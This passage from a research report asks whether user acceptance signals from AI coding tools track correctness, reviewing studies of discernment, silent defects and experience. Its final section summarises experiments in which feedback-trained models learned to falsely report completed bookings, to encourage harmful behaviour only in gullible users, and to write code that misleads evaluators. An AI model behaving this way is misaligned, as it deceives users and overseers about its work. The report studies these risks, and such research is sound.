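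In that dataset, the newcomers were the heavy users. They were new to pull requests, but not necessarily to programming. An experienced engineer who had always worked alone would count as a newcomer. A few automated accounts could also supply a large part of the total. Among the remaining developers, Cynthia and colleagues found similar usage between *core* developers, who write or review the largest shares of their projects' pull requests, and *peripheral* ones, except that a subset of the peripheral developers used agents far more than the rest.

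### Code completion: less experienced developers accepted more

The assumption that novices accept more comes from when AI coding tools mainly completed the line or function a developer was typing. In a 2023 analysis of GitHub Copilot, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards found that the least active developers accepted 31.9% of suggestions, while the most experienced accepted 26.2%. These groups can overlap, since a developer can be both inactive and highly skilled.

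The gap is also modest. In accept-only fine-tuning, a developer from the first group would contribute 22% more training examples per suggestion shown, so an experienced developer who saw twice as many suggestions would still contribute more overall.

Beginners can have good reason to accept more suggestions than experts do. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran field experiments with a coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more productivity from it. A suggestion that saves a beginner from looking up a library function may be worthless to an expert who was about to type the same thing. If the beginner accepts it and the expert doesn't, both have correctly judged its value to them, but their choices don't show whether the code was right.

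The early evaluation of Copilot in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* also found that users accepted a higher share of completions at weekends and outside working hours. Some of this difference could come from the same people being less strict at those times, but a larger share of hobbyists and hobby projects would produce the same pattern. Liu and colleagues found that agent use changes at weekends too, with fewer but longer sessions and relatively more activity from deep-loop users. A company that retrains on a few days of data would therefore get a different mix of people and projects depending on which days it picked.

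### Agents: experienced developers accept more

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a completion feature, Tab, and an agent. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's summary of the results for the company, reports that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. Each additional standard deviation of work experience was associated with an agent acceptance rate about 6% higher, relative to the average.

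*What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an article about the same research in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports a sample of 86,665 developers and a standard deviation of 6.6 years. The association remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority.

Both patterns appear in one company's product, so differences between companies' customers can't explain the reversal. A more likely reason is that developers have to describe a task well to an agent, but get completions without writing instructions. For each additional standard deviation of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before asking for code, and people who planned first had higher acceptance rates. If experienced developers describe their tasks better, they should get better work back and accept more of it without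 being any less strict.

Schulz offers two other explanations. Experienced developers may be more confident judging the agent's code, and so more willing to accept it. They may also give the agent narrower tasks that it can finish in fewer attempts. He had expected less experienced developers to use the agent more and accept more of its code, but writes that the opposite seems to be true. Although he gives no usage figures, his remark fits the Copilot data, where the heaviest users look like working developers.

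In the same data, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, a difference more than twice as large as the one associated with a standard deviation in years of work experience. Designers were also active users, sending 74.7 messages a week. Most designers presumably know less about programming than most engineers, so the claim that novices accept more seems wrong for people early in their careers but may be right for people who don't program for a living.

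Cursor's data also provide limited evidence about the quality of the accepted work. After the agent became the editor's default mode, companies merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant change in how often they reverted them. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership notes that the comparison included 24 organisations with access to the agent and eight without. With so few in the second group, Sarkar could easily have missed a moderate rise in reverts. The comparison also covers whole organisations, so it can't show whether junior or senior developers accepted the changes that their companies later reverted.

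The 6% difference in acceptance is small compared with the differences in volume. Two developers whose experience differs by 13 years would differ in acceptance by about 12%, while a typical coder in the Copilot data sent more than eight times as many turns as a typical reader. The pooled signal should therefore mainly reflect the users who send the most turns, unless the groups differ much more in *which* work they accept than in how much.

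### Approvals and interruptions

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, a figure that passed 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic infers that new users vet each action before it happens and so rarely need to stop a run, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

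Positive and negative signals come mostly from different people. New users click through approvals in about 80% of their sessions, and the most experienced do so in fewer than 60%, so the log of clicked approvals overrepresents newcomers. Interruptions come more from experienced users. If a new user and an experienced user each send the same number of turns, the experienced one supplies 64% of the interruptions. If the experienced user sends five times as many turns, that share rises to 90%. A company that rewards approvals and penalises interruptions would then learn what to do mostly from newcomers and what to avoid mostly from experienced users.

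Approvals also over-represent easy work. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

It is harder to tell whether experience itself makes people stricter. The curves cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users in the study were also extremely heavy users. People who disliked the tool would have left long before, and those who stayed may have been inclined to delegate from the start.

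A higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily reflect closer attention. Anthropic's expertise study found that prompts from experts at the task set off more than twice as many actions as prompts from novices. If long-standing users' turns similarly contain more actions than newcomers' turns, their 9% interruption rate per turn could mean no more interruptions per action than newcomers' 5% rate.

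Planning may also account for some of the rise. In the open-source sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the step in which the agent presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Users were stopping the agent before it had changed any code. If experienced Claude Code users plan more, as experienced Cursor users do, they will see more plans and so interrupt more, even if they are no stricter about each one.

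These habits have probably changed since then. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed and that 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Automatic review is now the default on most individual plans, so new users no longer start by reviewing every action themselves, and the difference between new and experienced users may have shrunk or disappeared.

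### How the work turns out

Novices at the task get worse results from the same agent. Anthropic's expertise study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. It then assessed whether the session had succeeded and whether there was hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, committed work or confirmation from the user.

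Novices' sessions reached this standard of *verified success* 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation, so easier assignments are unlikely to explain the whole gap. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices', even though the experts' troubled sessions involved more valuable and presumably harder tasks. Novices were also about three times as likely to give up on a troubled session with no code written.

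Novices' training signals come from a different sample of the agent's behaviour, since novices react to work that started from vaguer instructions and more often went wrong. If they judged as well as other users, their acceptance rate should be lower, because they see more bad work. An equal rate would suggest that they judge less well.

The study can't show whether that happens, because its measures overlap with the signals themselves. One of the three cues for rating expertise is whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the user, so experts in these data will send more corrections partly by definition. Verified success can rest on the user's own commit or expression of approval. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that this may be partly because managers are more likely to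 confirm when they get what they asked for, in which case positive signals partly reflect how readily people in an occupation express approval.

Baumann and colleagues come closer to comparing acceptance with quality. Users kept more of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the committed code ("vibe coding") than in collaborative sessions, but vibe-coded commits also introduced more potential vulnerabilities per line. The researchers scanned each commit with Semgrep, a program that looks for known insecure patterns. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per thousand lines, about three times the rate for collaborative commits (0.15). The rate for code that humans wrote alone was 0.12.

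Part of this gap arises because collaborative commits include safer lines written by people. But this dilution could explain the whole gap only if agents wrote about 9% of the lines in those commits. The paper's averages suggest that agents wrote closer to 40% in a typical collaborative session, although a few very large human-written commits could still lower the overall rate. Task choice could also matter, because people may vibe-code web apps that use databases and accept user input, and write lower-risk code themselves.

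Vibe coders pushed back about as often as users in other modes, and the largest group of vibe-coding sessions (36.7%) came from "expert nitpickers", who hold to a stable goal and correct the agent in detail. But their complaints seem to concern different things. Pushback was highest, at 74%, for two kinds of request, one of which was work on user interfaces. This may be because anyone can see a misplaced button, because agents do interfaces badly, or because people like to adjust them. A user can object to half of what the agent does and never notice that it has left a database open to attack. In the terms of the previous section, such a user has good discernment for visible flaws and little for hidden ones, and the pooled signal would pass on that difference.

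Developers can accept the same kind of pull request after different amounts of checking. Cynthia and colleagues found that core and peripheral developers together accepted 74.1% of agents' pull requests without modification. But peripheral developers were more likely to merge them without running any automated checks, while core developers more consistently required the checks to pass. A log of merges alone would not show this difference. Reviewers' comments might help to reveal it, but only 22% of the merged requests had one.

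The comparison is between roles in a project, not directly between skill levels. A senior engineer making a first contribution to someone else's project is peripheral there. Some peripheral developers may also work on projects that have no automated checks.

Rejections have the opposite problem, because the people who know a project best reject work for reasons that an outsider couldn't see. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines the comments that AI agents leave when reviewing code. Core developers accounted for over 72% of the cases where developers dismissed a comment because the design it criticised was intentional, but only 48% of the cases where they dismissed one because it was incorrect. An agent trained on core developers' rejections would learn partly to make fewer mistakes and partly to follow the conventions of particular projects, and those conventions might make it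 worse on other projects.

### What an acceptance rate cannot separate

None of these records measures discernment. As the first section's formula showed, an acceptance rate depends on the quality of the agent's work and the user's leniency and discernment, and many combinations of the three give the same rate. For example, if the average acceptance rate were 50%, the 6% relative increase Sarkar found would take it to 53%, and each of the four invented senior developers below would produce that increase.

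| | Work that is correct | Accepts correct work | Accepts flawed work | Discernment | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior developer | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 50% |
| Senior who gets better work | 66% | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 53% |
| Senior who is more lenient | 60% | 73% | 23% | 50 points | 53% |
| Senior who misses more flaws | 60% | 70% | 27.5% | 42.5 points | 53% |
| Senior who recognises more good work | 60% | 75% | 20% | 55 points | 53% |

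The first senior developer writes better prompts or picks tasks that suit the agent. Cynthia and colleagues found that core developers mostly gave agents documentation and tests, whereas peripheral developers spread their requests evenly over bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests. The second senior developer is readier to accept anything. Of the third and fourth, one has better judgement than the junior developer and the other has worse. A company that wanted to give more weight to discerning users would treat these two very differently, yet their acceptance rates are identical.

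Code survival and interruptions are just as ambiguous, but combining several signals might help. Someone who accepts nearly everything, never interrupts and later reverts a lot of code probably isn't checking the code before accepting it. The published studies don't report such combinations for individual users.

A company could learn more by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its users, an experiment it may already be running. When the agent improves, acceptance rises in proportion to the user's discernment, as with Ann and Ben. Suppose the new model is right ten percentage points more often. If acceptance rises by five points among senior developers and one point among juniors, their discernment is 50 and 10 points respectively.

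The company would need a measure of correctness that didn't depend on users' reactions, such as hidden tests. It would also have to assume that the new model's mistakes are as easy to spot as the old one's. If the new model's mistakes are subtler, users will accept more of its flawed work and seem more discerning than they are.

Without random assignment, user reactions are an unreliable way to compare agents. Between the first and second releases of Baumann and colleagues' dataset, in April and September 2026, the share of the agents' code that users kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents could explain the rise, but the users and tools changed along with the models. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

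Anthropic's figures for its own staff cover a more stable group. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have stepped in less because the work improved, or simply because they were coming to trust the tool. To separate these explanations, researchers have to show people work that the researchers already know to be right or wrong, as in the controlled tests of judgement in the next section.

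### Who the records leave out

All of these datasets are missing some users, often beginners who struggle. Baumann and colleagues' dataset misses abandoned sessions, so any survival rate from such data describes only sessions in which somebody thought the result worth committing. The people who installed their logging tool were early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool, whose employees presumably know how to direct an agent.

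The pull-request study's design excluded newcomers, as described above, and anyone who had used agents in more than one project, so it probably also misses some of the heaviest users. It covers only projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Sarkar's data come from organisations that use Cursor, which leaves out hobbyists and most students, the people usually meant in worries about novices' acceptance habits.

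The Copilot traces cover one week of use in the United States, in two Microsoft editors. A single week can't show who tried the agent, disliked it and never returned. The telemetry also contains no prompts, code, or records of users accepting or rejecting edits, so it can show that coders dominate the volume but not whether they are lenient. Cursor has data on experience and acceptance, but the published summaries don't break down acceptance by how much each person uses the agent. So nobody outside the companies can yet say whether the users who send the most signals also check the least. A company would need to know this before correcting for heavy users.

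Anthropic's expertise study leaves out sessions where Claude Code runs inside other companies' editors or where a program calls it automatically. The automated runs are a substantial share of activity, according to Anthropic, and many have no person watching. If a company counted the lack of complaint in those runs as approval, it would wrongly record scripts as its most easily satisfied heavy users.

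## User experiments: whether acceptance tracks correctness

In experiments where the researchers know which outputs are wrong, users' acceptance of an output is only loosely related to whether it is correct. Better programmers catch more errors but still miss many, and people who often use agents don't seem to catch more than people who rarely do.

### Computing discernment

Discernment is the difference between how often users accept correct work and how often they accept flawed work, so an experiment must include both to measure it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. This means they accepted 51% of the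 incorrect ones, so their discernment was 23 points. They felt about equally confident about both kinds of assertion, and plain-language explanations did not help overall.

The 49% alone would be misleading. It looks like coin-flipping, but a coin would also have rejected half of the correct assertions.

Measuring one person's discernment takes many trials. With $a$ and $b$ as before (the chances of accepting correct and flawed work) and $n$ pieces of each kind, the standard error of the estimate is

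$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)+b(1-b)}{n}}.$$

If a user accepts 90% of correct work and 50% of flawed work, the true gap between the two rates is 40 points. An estimate of that gap from 20 pieces of each kind still has a standard error of 13 points, so companies would find it much easier to compare groups of users than individuals.

Kaufman and Murali's participants also knew their job was to judge, whereas users at work are trying to finish something else, and checking takes time away from that.

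### Code completion: what people accepted and what helped them

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and others had either autocomplete or a chat assistant, run on models of different strengths.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted |
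|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% |

A company choosing among these models by acceptance rate would have put CodeLlama-34b last, although it apparently saved people more than a minute per task. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the times combine autocomplete with chat and the gap between acceptance rates of 5% and 9% could be due to chance. The gap between 5% and 15% is very unlikely to be due to chance, though, and those two models saved similar amounts of time.

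In 54% of the comments on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, users complained that it lacked context, and some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Each rejection may have been sensible, but the acceptance rate was still a poor measure of how much the model helped. Users were also 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it, so the rate partly depends on which users request suggestions.

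Whether users kept an accepted suggestion was a better guide to correctness than whether they accepted it. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed unchanged over the next minute more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Mozannar and colleagues used programming experience to balance their groups but didn't compare acceptance by experience.

The survival of accepted code can't reveal flaws that nobody notices, and security flaws often go unnoticed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. The 33 who had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI code model, wrote less secure solutions on four of the five. On a database task, 36% of them left the code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into ordinary input,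 compared with 7% of those without the assistant. Yet those with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than those without it did. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

Copying also varied with security experience. On the database task, people without such experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's outputs, while people with it copied 6.7%. On the encryption task, the figures were 22.4% and 9.2%. But when the task was to sign a message cryptographically, the experienced group copied slightly more, 16.7% against 15.0%, even though only 3% of the people with the assistant produced a secure answer. Experience seems to have helped with familiar flaws, but the usual mistake on the signing task came from a library with an unsafe source of randomness,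 which is presumably harder to spot than a badly built database query.

These copying rates don't separate secure outputs from insecure ones, so they can't show how well users told the two apart. But Perry and colleagues also measured how far each final answer differed from the assistant's closest output, and 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. Fine-tuning only on the text users copied would therefore have missed most of what made those answers secure.

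Novices differ from one another too. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first programming course work on one C++ exercise with Copilot and ChatGPT, and tracked their eye movements. All but one finished, so completion alone didn't show how badly some had struggled. Ten ran into difficulties such as solving the wrong problem or following a misleading suggestion, and struggling students often thought they had done better than they had.

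In the published averages, struggling students accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions and the others accepted 24.5%. One student who had five difficulties and never finished seems to have been grouped with those who had none. Moving that student changes the averages to 32.5% and 25.1%. Acceptance also varied widely among the struggling students. Four accepted 37–53% of suggestions, while four others accepted only 17–22%, and some of the latter complained that the constant interruptions broke their concentration. Struggling students later reworked or removed more of what they had accepted than the others did, so tracking whether accepted code survived would have corrected some of these false approvals. The study included no experts for comparison.

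### Agents: more finished work, less involvement

The studies above cover tools that offer a few lines or an answer at a time. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source agent that edits files and runs code by itself. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot every week but had never used a coding agent. Each participant spent 40 minutes with each tool on one type of task: online research and analysis, adding a feature, or fixing a bug.

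Participants got 25% of tasks right with Copilot and 60% with the agent. The agent also halved the time they had to put into tasks they got right, from 25.1 minutes to 12.5. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, and on balance participants preferred to keep using Copilot, even though they got fewer tasks right with it. Everyone was new to agents, so the study can't show how experience with them changes these results.

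Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, had 24 developers work on an unfamiliar codebase using Copilot's question-and-answer mode and its agent mode. The agent cut the average time by 61.7% and the reported workload by 57.4%, but the code was not significantly more correct. Developers also moved from actively working with the tool to passively supervising it. Passive supervisors send fewer corrections and interruptions, which a company could easily mistake for a sign of better work. With only 24 developers, the study could have missed a moderate gain in correctness.

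Better displays don't necessarily make people better judges either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology company used it for errands, and 10 of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In the third, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed and they felt more confident, even when they had missed an error. If a company released such a display, acceptance might rise without any improvement in the agent or in its users' judgement. None of the studies was designed to compare novices with experts.

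### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the claim about inexperienced users. The researchers asked 36 people to each build six short Python functions with a coding agent. For two of the functions the agent wrote correct code, for two it wrote code that visibly failed the supplied checks, and for two it wrote code with a *silent defect*, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

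Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects and handed in the other 43, so a log of acceptances would have recorded 61% of the silently flawed work as successful. In four of the 43 cases, the participant spotted the problem but failed to fix it, so a log that also included complaints would have been slightly more accurate.

Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants wrongly changed correct code. Any such changes would lower participants' discernment, so it was at most the share of defects they fixed. The table uses this upper limit and also includes Anthropic's earlier test with dangerous commands.

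| Who judged what | Accepted correct work | Accepted flawed work | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali: programmers, assertions | 74% | 51% | 23 points |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: Python beginners | at most 100% | 83% | at most 17 points |
| Same study: intermediate programmers | at most 100% | 61% | at most 39 points |
| Same study: advanced programmers | at most 100% | 43% | at most 57 points |
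| Claude Code testers, dangerous commands | at most 100% | 86% | at most 14 points |

Programming skill seems to help, but the groups were small and participants rated their own skill. The percentages amount to roughly two fixes in 12 attempts by the six beginners and eight in 14 by the seven advanced programmers.

Participants who frequently delegated long tasks to AI were not detectably better at fixing silent defects than those who rarely did. With only 36 participants, the study could not detect a correlation weaker than about 0.33, so experience may still help modestly. Even so, the experiment provides little support for companies giving extra weight to long-standing or heavy users on the assumption that they judge better.

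These results suggest dilution in the sense of the earlier theory, because beginners' feedback still pushes the agent towards correct work, but more weakly than advanced programmers' feedback does. If the agent were correct ten percentage points more often, acceptance would rise by up to 5.7 points among the advanced programmers and up to 1.7 among the beginners. On those figures, a beginner would have to send more than three times as many signals to have the same influence as an advanced programmer.

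Beginners would push the agent toward flawed work only if they accepted flawed work more often than correct work. This experiment wasn't designed to find that, because it didn't make the flawed code more attractive than the correct code. A better test would include flawed work that looks more polished than the correct version, since models trained to convince evaluators may learn to produce such work.

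The type of defect mattered even more than the participant's skill. Only 8% of participants fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", while 75% fixed a billing function that ignored refunds. An agent trained on these participants' reactions would get a strong signal about refunds, a weak one about boundary cases, and presumably the strongest one about code that fails its checks.

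### Confidence and checking as signs of scrutiny

The same experiment suggests that a company can't reliably identify careful users by asking how sure they are. People who missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and the less skilled participants weren't correspondingly less confident. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who caught one defect and missed the other generally said they had checked more thoroughly the time they caught it.

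Visible checking was also a poor guide to correctness. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check. But in 23 cases they did nothing more specific than rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to review its own code. In 35 cases they produced output that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't understand what it meant. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes a similar shortcut among working developers, some of whom treat test results as guarantees that code is correct. A log can therefore contain many test runs from a user who never tested the faulty part.

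Time on task looks more promising. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the gap overstates how well time would predict detection.

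*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using separate attention checks during programming tasks. The students who accepted more completions did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. Both studies are correlational, and a slow response can also mean that the user has stepped away.

### Whether experience brings scrutiny

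In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the evaluation group METR studied 16 developers who had good reason to be strict because they had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

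The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, all said they had to modify it, and screen recordings showed them spending about 9% of their time reviewing it and cleaning it up. This is good evidence that they scrutinized the code, but the trial had no novices for comparison. The 44% is also not comparable with the acceptance rates of students using Copilot, because the developers requested Cursor's generations, while Copilot's suggestions appear during typing.

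The same developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is dated. The misjudgement still matters for signals such as continued use, because these developers kept choosing tools that slowed them down.

The trial shows overconfidence about the tools' usefulness, but it doesn't show that experts overlook flaws, because someone can catch every error in a piece of code without noticing that the checking took an hour. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which advanced programmers let through 43% of the silent defects, is better evidence that experts overlook flaws.

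In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey with 116 respondents, those with more years of experience also said they read AI-generated code more carefully. The link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.27, which leaves over 90% of the variation in reading habits unexplained. Experienced developers may also be more aware that they ought to read the code and so overstate how carefully they do, which would inflate the correlation. Only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running it, a third of the share in METR's trial, where developers worked on mature projects with demanding standards. Almost all (99.1%) had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

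Scrutiny takes effort for experts, too. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased the mental workload of understanding code at every level of experience. People who knew Java better read code more efficiently without AI, but this didn't reduce the extra attention needed to work with AI. The extra effort might tire experts as much as anyone else, although the study measured workload, not missed errors.

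Success also seems to make people less vigilant. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it fits the decline in the Claude Code testers' vigilance over a session. None of these studies follows novices and experts through the same long session, so it is unclear whether the experts' advantage lasts.

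An experiment to settle the question would separately record each person's experience with the tool, programming and the task. It would give each person dozens of correct and flawed pieces of work over several hours, including flawed work that looks better than the correct version, and log the same accepts, undos and interruptions that a company would train on. Planting errors on a large scale is feasible. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom tool, deployed across 2,636 student sessions, that deliberately added small bugs to AI-generated code. The tool also gave students feedback, and a test of whether people notice errors unprompted would have to leave that feedback out. A company running the experiment on paying customers would also have to remove every planted bug they missed before it reached their real work.

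## Training experiments with weak or easily swayed evaluators

The third link of the claim is that the agent learns from users' failure to notice flaws. Researchers have tested this by training small models on feedback from real or simulated people who judge badly. In two experiments from 2024, models became better at winning approval without becoming better at the task, though a later re-run undermined part of the second result. Newer methods that learn from users' edits and messages have mostly improved the models, but they rely on users who know what they want and push the work towards it.

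### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Another copy of the same model played most of the users. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and the researchers trained it on the ones that users liked most and least. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which makes well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped improving.

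The researchers tried four kinds of conversation: therapy-like chats, ticket bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and political questions. At first every user was *gameable*, meaning a harmful response could get a good rating from them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft in the therapy chats and agreeing with extreme political views.

The booking task is the closest to an agent's work, because the model used a tool whose results the user couldn't see. The tool returned an error, and users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted this. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. These users rated false claims of success above honest reports of failure, so their discernment was negative and training on their ratings rewarded lying.

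A second experiment mixed two kinds of user in the therapy chats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a background for each user, implying either that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions. Only the first kind, the gameable users, rewarded the model for supporting harmful plans. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the vast majority of users appropriately. The effect showed little sign of fading when the group was even smaller. It also appeared when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible, so the model could evidently use other clues.

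This result matches the earlier algebra. If the model had been unable to tell the groups apart, each gameable user would have needed about 49 times as much influence as an ordinary user to change the model's behaviour.

Average scores hid the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models, and the scores often barely changed, even when every user had been gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the model scored the same as before training. A model that misbehaves with all of those users and no others gives a harmful response in 2% of its conversations, which is easy to mistake for noise. A test may not trigger the behaviour if its prompts lack clues that the user is gameable. Average user ratings also go up, so an A/B test would favour the new model. Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either, because the model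 almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved scores on the public tests but did little to reduce harm in therapy chats. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at detecting.

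The experiment is strong evidence that training can pass a minority's bad judgement on to a model, at least when the minority rewards harmful responses and leaves recognisable clues. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. But no real people took part, and the gameable users preferred the bad response, unlike users who accept everything.

A small group of users can also change the answers everyone else gets. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) finds that a small amount of deliberately misleading feedback is enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

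### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models trained in the usual way with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would learn to fool real people. For questions about long stories, the researchers started with LLaMA-2-7B, which had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. They trained one version with a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes.

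For programming problems, which had 34 tests each on average, they started with Deepseek-Coder-7B and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. In all three cases they trained the model with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

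People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
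|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the agent was trained on judgements of arguments, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. In the Chatbot Arena version, about half the answers were right both before and after training, so discernment is roughly one minus twice the error rate, and it fell from about 18 points to 4. Discernment therefore depends on the agent as well as the user, and a company's measurement of it could be out of date after the next round of training.

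The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they weren't putting in less effort. But the trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code, and the wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's version fooled its evaluator. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people much less.

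The programming reward resembles feedback from a user who checks only the easy cases, as many participants did in the experiment on silent defects. However, Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so we can't tell from their study whether weaker evaluators produce a more misleading model.

The story results now look much less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the study's code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that training had cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) to under 500, which made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model, which was never given the story, couldn't identify correct answers. Training could reward only persuasive argument. Carroll also co-led the study of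 gameable users, so this critique doesn't come from someone who doubts the general risk.

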